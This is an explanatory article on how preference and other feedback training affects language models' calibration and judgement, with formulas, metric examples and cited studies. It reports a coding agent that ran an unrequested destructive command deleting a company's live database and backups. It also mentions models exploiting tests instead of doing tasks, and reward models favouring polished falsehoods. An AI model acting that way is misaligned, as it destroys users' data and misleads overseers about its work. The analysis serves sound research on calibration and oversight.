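# How feedback training shapes language models' judgement of plans, situations and their own errors

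## What a model judges, and how feedback trains it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text (a token), given the text before it. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, which yields a base model, and then train it further with feedback on its responses. The feedback may come from people choosing the better of two answers, a program checking whether an answer is correct, an expert approving or rejecting a proposed step, or someone observing how things turned out. This later training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent, which acts through software tools. It can also change the model's judgement, meaning its assessment of a plan, a situation or its own work, wherever one can check that assessment against an outcome, a rule or informed opinion.

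### Three judgements in one request

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to move a company's live database to a new server tonight. To judge the plan, the agent has to assess whether the copy will finish before customers log in, whether the application will run on the new server, and whether the team can return to the old server if something breaks. What happens next will show whether its judgement was right.

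A sound plan can still be wrong for the situation. In a database migration, for example, the user may have no authority over live systems, a company rule may forbid such changes without a tested backup, or the request may fit two different databases. Judging a situation means deciding whether to act, ask, wait or refuse. The outcome is an unreliable test of that decision because a reckless migration sometimes succeeds, so the standard is usually a rule or the opinion of informed people.

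Judging its own errors requires a model to estimate the chance that it will fail at a task and the chance that an answer it has finished is wrong. The chance of failing depends on who does the task. A migration that an experienced engineer completes nine times in ten may go wrong far more often with a model that loses track of long command sequences.

All three failed together in an incident on 24 April 2026. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, as its founder Jer Crane recounts in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment (a copy for testing), met a problem with credentials and tried to fix it unasked. Business Today's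 *It took 9 seconds* (2026) instead describes the task as routine optimisation with an instruction to clean up unused resources. It also reprints the explanation the agent gave when the team confronted it. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not verified the guess, and had run a destructive command that nobody requested. This is weak evidence of what the model could have judged beforehand, because the model wrote it after the damage and in reply to an accusation. Techzine also faults the infrastructure, which had an access token with broad permissions, no confirmation step, and backups on the same volume as the data.

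Judging a migration script is a different ability from writing one, so a model may write sound scripts most of the time and still be unable to pick out unsound ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) similarly distinguishes what a model should know from what it should produce, giving the example of a coding assistant that should understand common programming mistakes in order to correct them, but avoid them in the code it writes.

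Predicting what an evaluator will like is a different task again. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model, which predicts which of two responses people prefer. On a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it picked the better response 86% of the time. In each of its three most confident mistakes, it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the answer it preferred said that American presidential elections have 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them to win (the real figures are 538 and 270). Researchers had written that answer by hand, and the reward model had trained only on model-written text, so the case may be untypical, but it clearly shows that a model can be good at predicting approval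 and still misjudge what is true.

### From raw text to a reward

Pretraining adjusts the model to make the next token in its training text as probable as possible. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, it minimises the sum of $-\log \pi(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. A model that does this well reproduces the text's mistakes along with its knowledge. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because users want their goals met but pretraining optimises only for likely text.

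In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this copies good behaviour without any account of what makes it good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers try to infer the aim behind the behaviour, usually from pairwise comparisons in which the model produces two responses to one prompt and an evaluator picks one. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with models, sometimes about plans and decisions, and choose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn.

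Comparisons are more practical than ratings. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give either an absolute score, and ranking four responses yields six pairs to train on, while rating them yields four numbers. The labels are still noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

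To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $\succ$ means "the evaluator prefers", $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the evaluator chose and $y_l$ is the one rejected. This makes people's choices as probable as possible under the scores.

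The formula uses only the differences between scores. Rafailov and colleagues observe that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the resulting policy. A one-point gap can therefore separate two migration plans that both lose data, or two that both work. The scores predict which plan an evaluator will choose, but not whether either will succeed. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, but only in that its probabilities matched the frequencies of people's choices.

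### The reweighting formula

In the last stage the reward model scores new responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, which is the model in training seen as a probability distribution over responses. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first part is the average reward of responses from the policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, usually the fine-tuned model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the policy's own responses, and is zero when the two policies are identical. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

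The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the responses. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the policy that earns the most reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even when the reward captures people's wishes perfectly. They add that users can measure a model's uncertainty from its full distribution over answers, and that they lose this ability when the distribution collapses.

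The objective has an exact solution. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, it is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}$$

Training multiplies each response's old probability by the exponential of $\beta$ times its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses $y'$, so that the new probabilities add up to one. (Many papers multiply the penalty by $\beta$ instead, which makes the exponent $r/\beta$.) The proof rewrites the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with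 the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, so the formula applies to a sequence of database commands as well as a single reply.

Suppose that before training, the model responds to the database request by starting at once in 60% of cases, asking for a tested backup in 30%, and in the other 10% writing that it cannot tell whether the migration is safe. Evaluators like decisiveness, so starting at once earns a reward of 1 and the other two responses earn 0. With $\beta = 1$, the first response gets a weight of $0.6 \times 2.72 = 1.63$, the others keep 0.3 and 0.1, and after division the probabilities are about 80%, 15% and 5%. With $\beta = 2$, they are 92%, 6% and 2%. The model is now more likely to start at once, although the migration is exactly as risky as before. The two responses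 with equal rewards keep their ratio of three to one, and a response that had no probability at the start would still have none. Training makes whatever goes with high reward more common, whether that is accuracy or sycophancy (endorsing a user's view against the facts).

Real training only approximates this endpoint. Bai and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.001, which corresponds to $\beta = 1000$. At the optimum, a lead of one point would multiply a response's odds by $e^{1000}$. Their policies typically stayed within a divergence of 100 from the starting policy, which suggests that training stopped well short of the optimum. The formula is therefore more reliable for the direction of change than for its size.

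Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, solves the formula for the reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where the hard-to-compute term $Z(x)$ cancels. Developers can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

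### What each kind of feedback observes

The reward in the reweighting formula does not have to come from human preferences. It can also come from other signals, which differ in how much of the world they measure.

| Feedback signal | What it observes | In the database request |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between responses | Two texts side by side | An engineer reads two migration plans and picks one |
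| Check of correctness | Whether the result passes a fixed test | A program compares the records in the old and new databases |
| Approval of a proposed step | The step and the state of the task before anyone acts | An administrator allows or blocks the command that shuts down the old server |
| Later outcome | What happened after the action | The team counts failed bookings the next morning |
| Another model's assessment | The response and written grading instructions | A second model scores the plan against the company's checklist |

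A preference depends on what the evaluator can see and has time to check. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which people watched flat images of a robotic hand while training it to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. The survey also cites an experiment in which people reviewing summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

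A correctness reward, typically 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 otherwise, doesn't depend on the evaluator's taste. Developers call training on it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Shapira and colleagues argue that a biased preference reward reflects the raters' inclinations, whereas a correctness reward that favours bad answers results from a badly specified test. For instance, a test that only counts database records would pass a migration that attached every booking to the wrong customer.

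Approval of a step is foresight feedback. The administrator must predict what the command will do, so the feedback can be no better than that prediction. Hindsight feedback is based on the later outcome, so the evaluator doesn't have to predict it. But this feedback arrives late, reflects luck as well as skill, and does little to show which of forty commands caused the failure. Preference training has a similar problem. Chaudhari and colleagues note that most reward models score only a complete output, which makes learning slower.

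When another model does the grading, people may supply only the written instructions, so feedback takes little human effort. But the grader may share misconceptions with the model being trained, and it will then give a good score to a plan that rests on one of them.

### What a model can tell and what it says

All these signals reward what a model writes or does. Its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, change only as a by-product. A model can tell good plans from bad, in the sense used here, if an observer could reliably sort the plans by its activations or output probabilities. The text it produces may not reflect that distinction. *FAITH* (2026), a proposal for training models to answer in line with their internal knowledge, calls this discrepancy the "gap between knowing and telling". The gap can exist without any fault in the feedback. *Internal Knowledge Without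 External Expression* (2026) reports on a model of Classical Chinese whose output probabilities showed signs of uncertainty that its wording never did, although its training text contained expressions of doubt.

The evidence therefore needs to show whether feedback training changes the distinctions a model can make or only the text it produces, because the remedies differ. If the database agent's activations separate safe migrations from dangerous ones while its text recommends both, developers can reward more candid text or read the activations directly. If the activations do not separate them, rewarding candour cannot bring out a distinction the agent lacks, and the agent will have to learn more about migrations.

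Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base, fine-tuned and fully trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each version true and false statements about simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and computed the difference between its average activations for the true statements and for the false ones. They used this difference, the "truthfulness direction", to classify statements on other topics. A classifier built from the base model was 81% to 99% accurate on the fully trained model, always within four percentage points of one built from the trained model itself. Adding the base model's direction to the trained model's activations also flipped its answers between "true" and "false" about as well as adding the trained model's own direction did, so the model was using this information.

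Refusal changed much more. The fully trained model refused every harmless request the team tried when they added its own refusal direction to its activations, but only 8% when they added the base model's direction. Training thus left the internal marker of truth largely in place but changed the mechanism behind refusal. The marker did become more accurate on some topics and less accurate on others. With each model's own classifier, accuracy on statements about cities rose from 81% in the base model to 95% in the trained one, while accuracy on statements about inventors fell from 93% to 89%.

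*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared repeated answers from Qwen3-14B before and after its later training. The share of questions on which all the answers meant the same thing rose from 1.0% to 28.5%, so agreement among repeated answers became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The trained model's individual token probabilities still carried some information about errors, with a discrimination score of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance.

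Both comparisons are only indirect evidence about the database agent. They concern short factual answers from models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The finished models had also been through several kinds of training, so neither before-and-after difference can be attributed to a single feedback signal. Whether a migration will work depends on facts about a particular server that no pretraining text contains, and a stable marker for true sentences about cities is little reason to expect one for plans.

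## How judgement is measured

A single forecast is hard to score. If an agent gives a database migration a 70% chance of succeeding and it fails, the forecast may still have been sound, since about three in ten migrations given that chance should fail. Researchers therefore collect many judgements, record what happened in each case and score the whole set. The scores measure calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of success, and discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures.

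### Two forecasters and 100 tasks

Take an agent that attempts 100 migrations and completes 30. Let $p_i$ be the confidence a forecaster gives to task $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$,

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = c) = c.$$

No finite set of tasks can test this at every level. They therefore sort the tasks into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

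$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of successes in a bin, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the bin's average confidence. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

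$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p_{+} > p_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{+} = p_{-})$$

The Brier score reflects both properties, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A constant forecaster gives every migration a 30% chance of success, while an overconfident one gives a 90% chance to each migration that will succeed and a 70% chance to each that will fail.

| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Mean confidence minus success rate |
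|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.52 | 1 | 0.346 | +0.46 |
| Overconfident, after rescaling | about 0 | 1 | about 0 | about 0 |

All the constant forecaster's tasks fall in one bin, where confidence and success rate are both 30%. Every success therefore ties with every failure in confidence. The Brier score is $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$. The overconfident forecaster is off by 0.1 on 30 tasks and by 0.7 on 70, so its ECE is $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.52$ and its Brier score is $0.3 \times 0.1^2 + 0.7 \times 0.7^2 = 0.346$. But in all 2,100 pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher confidence.

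The constant forecaster has the better ECE and Brier score, but it can't help someone decide which migration needs an engineer on call, because it gives every migration the same number. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model guesses at random on four-option questions with 25% confidence in each option. Its ECE is zero and its accuracy is 25%.

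The overconfident forecaster's numbers are wrong but in the right order, so rescaling can correct them. One method is Platt scaling, which converts a confidence $p$ into log-odds, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and replaces $p$ with $\sigma(az + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers fit $a$ and $b$ on tasks whose outcomes they know. With $a = 10$ and $b = -15.2$, 90% becomes 99.9% and 70% becomes 0.1%. Because rescaling keeps the order of the forecasts, it does not change AUROC, and it cannot separate successes from failures if the forecaster gives every task the same number. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that rescaling a coding model's confidence in finished patches reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the model was still poor at telling good patches from bad. The correction also works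 only if new tasks resemble those used for the fit.

Splitting the Brier score into parts separates the two faults. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes the standard split as miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes. The uncertainty here is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The constant forecaster scores $0 - 0 + 0.21 = 0.21$, and the overconfident one scores $0.346 - 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.346$. The overconfident forecaster's entire score is therefore miscalibration, which rescaling could remove.

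### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is $q$ and states $p$ expects a penalty of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Absolute error, $|p - y|$, lacks this property. Its expected value is $q + p(1-2q)$, so someone who believes 30% does best by saying 0%. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is proper too, and its penalty for calling something impossible that then occurs is infinite.

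ECE is not strictly proper, so a forecaster who knows exactly which migrations will fail can say 30% for all of them and still score a perfect zero, as long as 30% matches the overall rate. ECE also doesn't show whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out, so Kaddour and colleagues also report the mean confidence minus the success rate.

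The result also depends on the bins. If one bin covers everything from 50% to 100%, the overconfident forecaster's ECE drops from 0.52 to 0.46, because doubt about the successes cancels some of the excess confidence about the failures. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true error and can severely understate it. With limited data, very fine bins mostly record noise, because one lucky success in a bin of ten tasks moves the accuracy by ten points. The choice between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of predictions seems to matter less, at least in question answering, where *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) found little difference.

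### Getting a confidence from a model

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters. Xiao and colleagues divide the probability of one letter by the total for all the letters offered. This method requires access to token probabilities and works badly for free text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model has to divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", even though they are the same answer.

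Stated confidence avoids both difficulties. The model writes its confidence as text, such as "80%", and the number can apply to a whole migration plan. But because the number is text, feedback can change it without changing what the model knows.

Researchers can also ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. Semantic entropy does this by grouping the answers by meaning and computing $-\sum_k f_k \log f_k$, where $f_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. A low value doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) note that scores of this kind tend to track correctness but are not estimates of the probability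 of being correct. To convert a score into a probability, they train a small classifier on questions with known answers. Its inputs are the original score and the model's record on similar questions.

Three further measures differ in what the model is judging:

- P(True) is the probability that a given answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question and a proposed answer, offer "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability of "(A)". In one version they first show it five of its own sampled answers for comparison.
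- P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, before it has proposed an answer. The same team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an added output layer, to predict the share that were right.
- P(IS), for "I succeed", is the probability that an agent will complete a task. Kaddour and colleagues write it as $P(\mathrm{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$, where $M$ is the underlying model, $t$ is the task and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available. A separate agent built on the same model gives the estimate before the work starts, partway through, or once the patch is finished.

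P(IK) involves extra training, so it measures what a model can learn to report, which may be more than it would have written unprompted. It also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, which a model picking at random would get right about three times in four.

Some methods for long tasks multiply the confidences a model gives at each step. At 95% per step, the product is 60% after ten steps and 13% after forty, so it falls with length even when the model's confidence stays the same. Because longer attempts also tend to fail more often, the product can predict failure from length alone. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested for this by replacing the agents' confidences with random numbers, and separately by using one divided by the number of steps. These substitutes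 still detected some failures on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, though the effect was small on another benchmark, REAL. A good AUROC from multiplied confidences should therefore be compared with the AUROC from length alone.

### What counts as being right

Every $y_i$ in these formulas depends on a standard of success, and different standards can give different results for the same plan. A formal validator is a program that checks a plan or proof against explicit rules. For a migration, it could confirm that each command's preconditions hold before it runs and that the final state matches the goal. The check is exact, but it covers only the encoded rules. If those rules don't include the fact that customers log in at six in the morning, a plan that keeps the database offline until eight will pass.

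Running tests checks the real program instead of a description. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, and counted a patch as a success if it passed the tests. Tests miss whatever their writers did not think to check, and a model can sometimes pass them without doing the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation problems, cites a report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which models exploited visible test cases or the testing software instead of doing the task. A faulty patch that passes is counted as a success, so a model that rightly doubts it looks underconfident.

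A plan's later outcome reflects factors that validators and tests leave out, but it also depends on luck and can be observed only if someone carries out the plan. If a team rejects a migration plan, nobody learns whether it would have worked, so a data set of observed outcomes mostly covers plans that looked good to somebody beforehand.

Judgements of situations, such as whether an agent should have asked for permission first, are often compared with the majority view of informed people. Researchers sometimes assess research proposals this way too, since the results may be years away. But experts can make the same mistake, and they often disagree. In preference labelling, for example, annotators agree with each other only about 70% of the time. If a model agrees with an annotator equally often, it might be making errors in the other 30%, or it might be as good as another annotator.

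Community reception, such as citations, votes or conference acceptance, provides far more data than a panel of experts can. But it measures attention as well as quality, and famous authors and fashionable subjects attract more attention. This standard is especially awkward for studying feedback training, because training on people's approval may improve a model's predictions of what a community will like without improving its judgement of quality.

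### How a good test gives a bad number

Suppose a faulty test records one result in ten wrongly, at random. Among the 100 migrations, three successes are recorded as failures and seven failures as successes. A forecaster who knew every true result, and forecast 100% for each success and 0% for each failure, would get an ECE of 0.10, a Brier score of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.87. Random label noise makes every good forecaster look worse. Systematic noise does more harm because it can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. For example, if the test passes polished but wrong answers, a forecaster who is fooled by polish will score better than one who isn't.

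A low base rate can also make an uninformative forecast score well. If an agent completes two tasks in 100, a forecaster who always says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.02, against 0.25 for always saying 50%, without distinguishing the tasks that succeed from those that fail. Kadavath and colleagues saw this with small models on programming problems, where nearly every answer was wrong and a low Brier score was easy to get. One remedy is to compare the score with that of a constant forecast at the base rate. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes such skill scores, in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the reference. For the Brier score, the skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference score. The overconfident forecaster gets $1 - 0.346/0.21 = -0.65$, so the skill score should still be reported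 with an AUROC.

AUROC doesn't depend directly on the base rate, but it is imprecise when there are few successes. With 22 successes among 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues obtained one AUROC of 0.57 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.70, which includes the chance level of 0.5. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve because it is commonly thought to handle rare successes better. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this measure is not generally superior and can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common.

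*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) argues that judgement must be tested on tasks where failures are silent and predictable. An error message would let any method detect a failure, and no method could detect an unpredictable one.

A model whose pretraining data included a benchmark's solutions can recall which plan worked instead of judging the plans, so a fair test of forecasting needs outcomes that postdate the model's training data. Answers can also leak during the evaluation. Kaddour and colleagues gave their estimating agents read-only access to the code so that the agents could not run the tests and copy the result.

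The wording of a prompt can reveal the verdict the researchers want. Kaddour and colleagues asked some agents to review a patch and others to find its bugs. With GPT-5.2-Codex, asking for bugs lowered confidence by 0.11 on patches that passed and by 0.12 on patches that failed, so the agent became more pessimistic but no better at telling good patches from bad ones. A set of cases can also reveal the verdict. If the user is wrong in every item of a sycophancy test, a model that always disagrees will score perfectly, so the test needs matched items in which the user is right.

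### Before and after training

None of these scores alone shows what feedback training did. An overconfident assistant's base model may have been just as overconfident, or the assistant may have learned its confident tone from supervised fine-tuning. A causal claim requires comparing the same model before and after feedback training, with the same tasks, prompts, sampling settings and marking. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, compare ECE for versions of Llama-3.1-8B after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimization.

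The same prompt may not work for both a base model and its feedback-trained version, because a base model continues text and may ignore a request to state a percentage. Comparing their stated confidence could then measure only how well each version follows instructions. Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this problem, since researchers can read the probabilities of the answer letters from both versions. The layout must also stay the same, because it can affect calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt improved calibration, and that replacing one option with "none of the above" made it worse.

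Training also changes what the model can do. Suppose it completes 30 of 100 tasks before training and 60 after, and gives a confidence of 70% for every task both times. Its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.10 although its confidence has not changed. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. When a model forecasts its own success, an increase in skill changes the outcomes. Researchers can address this by also having both versions judge one fixed set of answers or plans, so that every $y_i$ stays the same.

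To attribute a change to one kind of feedback, researchers need a second training run that has the same starting point, prompts and amount of training but a different reward. They also need to know how much the result varies by chance. Only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles in a review cited by Ulurmak and Kurban used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

With this design, comparing ECE and AUROC helps show what training has damaged. If ECE rises on the fixed set while AUROC holds steady, training has changed the model's confidence scores but kept their order, and rescaling may repair them. If AUROC falls, the scores carry less information about which answers are right, and researchers have to examine the model's activations to find out whether they still contain that information.

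## Preference training and confidence

How much preference training harms calibration depends on which kind of confidence researchers measure. In most comparisons, it makes the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters too extreme. The confidence a model writes out is often too high before preference training, and the evidence that training makes it worse is more mixed.

### Early evidence, 2022 and 2023

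The first results come from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, far weaker than today's models. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with size in almost every case, and the largest model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. When asked whether a proposed answer was true, the largest model was again well calibrated, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

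The models were worse at judging their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct, mostly stayed close to 50%. With 20 examples, the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. P(IK), a trained prediction of whether the model can answer a question, had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia, which it was trained on. The AUROC fell to 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on story completion, so the models' ability to predict what they could answer carried over only partly to new kinds of question.

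The same team then examined a policy it had trained from these base models with RLHF, and found that it was very poorly calibrated. Dividing the policy's logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) by 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three tests. Kadavath and colleagues call this a "quick experiment" and warn that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that such an adjustment can't fix.

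OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a similar before-and-after comparison on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The base model had an ECE of 0.007, and the finished model 0.074. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the increase, because the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. But OpenAI's post-training also used other feedback, including a separate reward for refusing harmful requests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human preferences.

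### Why one temperature can repair so much

The number 2.5 is a temperature, written $T$. A model with logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for $K$ options gives option $j$ the probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Suppose a base model gives a 70% chance that a database copy will finish before customers log in. If the only options are "yes" and "no", the gap between their logits is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If training multiplies the logits by 2.5, the gap becomes 2.12 and the probability rises to 89%. Dividing the new logits by 2.5 restores the original 70%. With four options at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the same multiplication gives 59%, 29%, 10% and 2%. The order of the options doesn't change, so the model picks the same answer and is right just as often, but its confidence in that answer is 19 points too high.

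Sharpening can, however, change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two options on one question, and on another gives 45% to its top option and spreads the rest evenly over three others. Sharpening that raises the 45% to 76% leaves the first question at 50%, so the answer that was less certain now ranks higher. Temperature can therefore change AUROC when there are more than two options, unlike Platt scaling of a single number.

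Sharpening doesn't require evaluators who like confidence. Take a group of two-option questions that a model cannot tell apart, where its favourite answer is right with probability $p$. If evaluators give 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, the favourite earns $p$ on average and the alternative earns $1-p$. Under the reweighting formula, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta(2p-1).$$

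With $\beta = 3$, training raises a 70% belief to 89%. For an original belief $p$ near 50%, the log-odds are approximately $2(2p-1)$, so training multiplies them by about $1 + \beta/2 = 2.5$. Dividing the trained log-odds by a single temperature of 2.5 undoes most of the change. The 70% belief drops from 89% to 69%, and a 95% belief, which training had raised to 99.6%, drops to 91%.

This calculation is idealised. At the optimum for $\beta = 1000$, nearly every favourite would have a probability indistinguishable from 100%, and in practice no temperature could recover the differences between them. The repair at a temperature of 2.5 presumably worked because training stopped well short of that optimum.

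### Collapse onto one option

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to a related effect called preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. A policy that reflected their preferences would divide its probability between the two in that ratio. In practice, training tends to overshoot:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)+\pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

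Some researchers argue that a tendency learned in preference training carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

The repair is further fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with known answers, from MMLU and two other question sets. For each question $x$ with correct letter $y$, training minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so a model that puts 99% on answers that are right 70% of the time has a higher average loss than if it put 70% on them. Preference training has no such penalty for overconfidence. The table gives ECE on 2,000 held-out questions of the same kinds, and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that the fine-tuning did not include.

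| Model | After preference training | After temperature scaling | After fine-tuning | ARC: temperature scaling | ARC: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Olmo2-7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

On familiar kinds of question, fine-tuning reduced ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, and accuracy rose slightly. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling, which fits only one number, did as well as fine-tuning or better for two of the four models. Xiao and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell whether the fine-tuned models became better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

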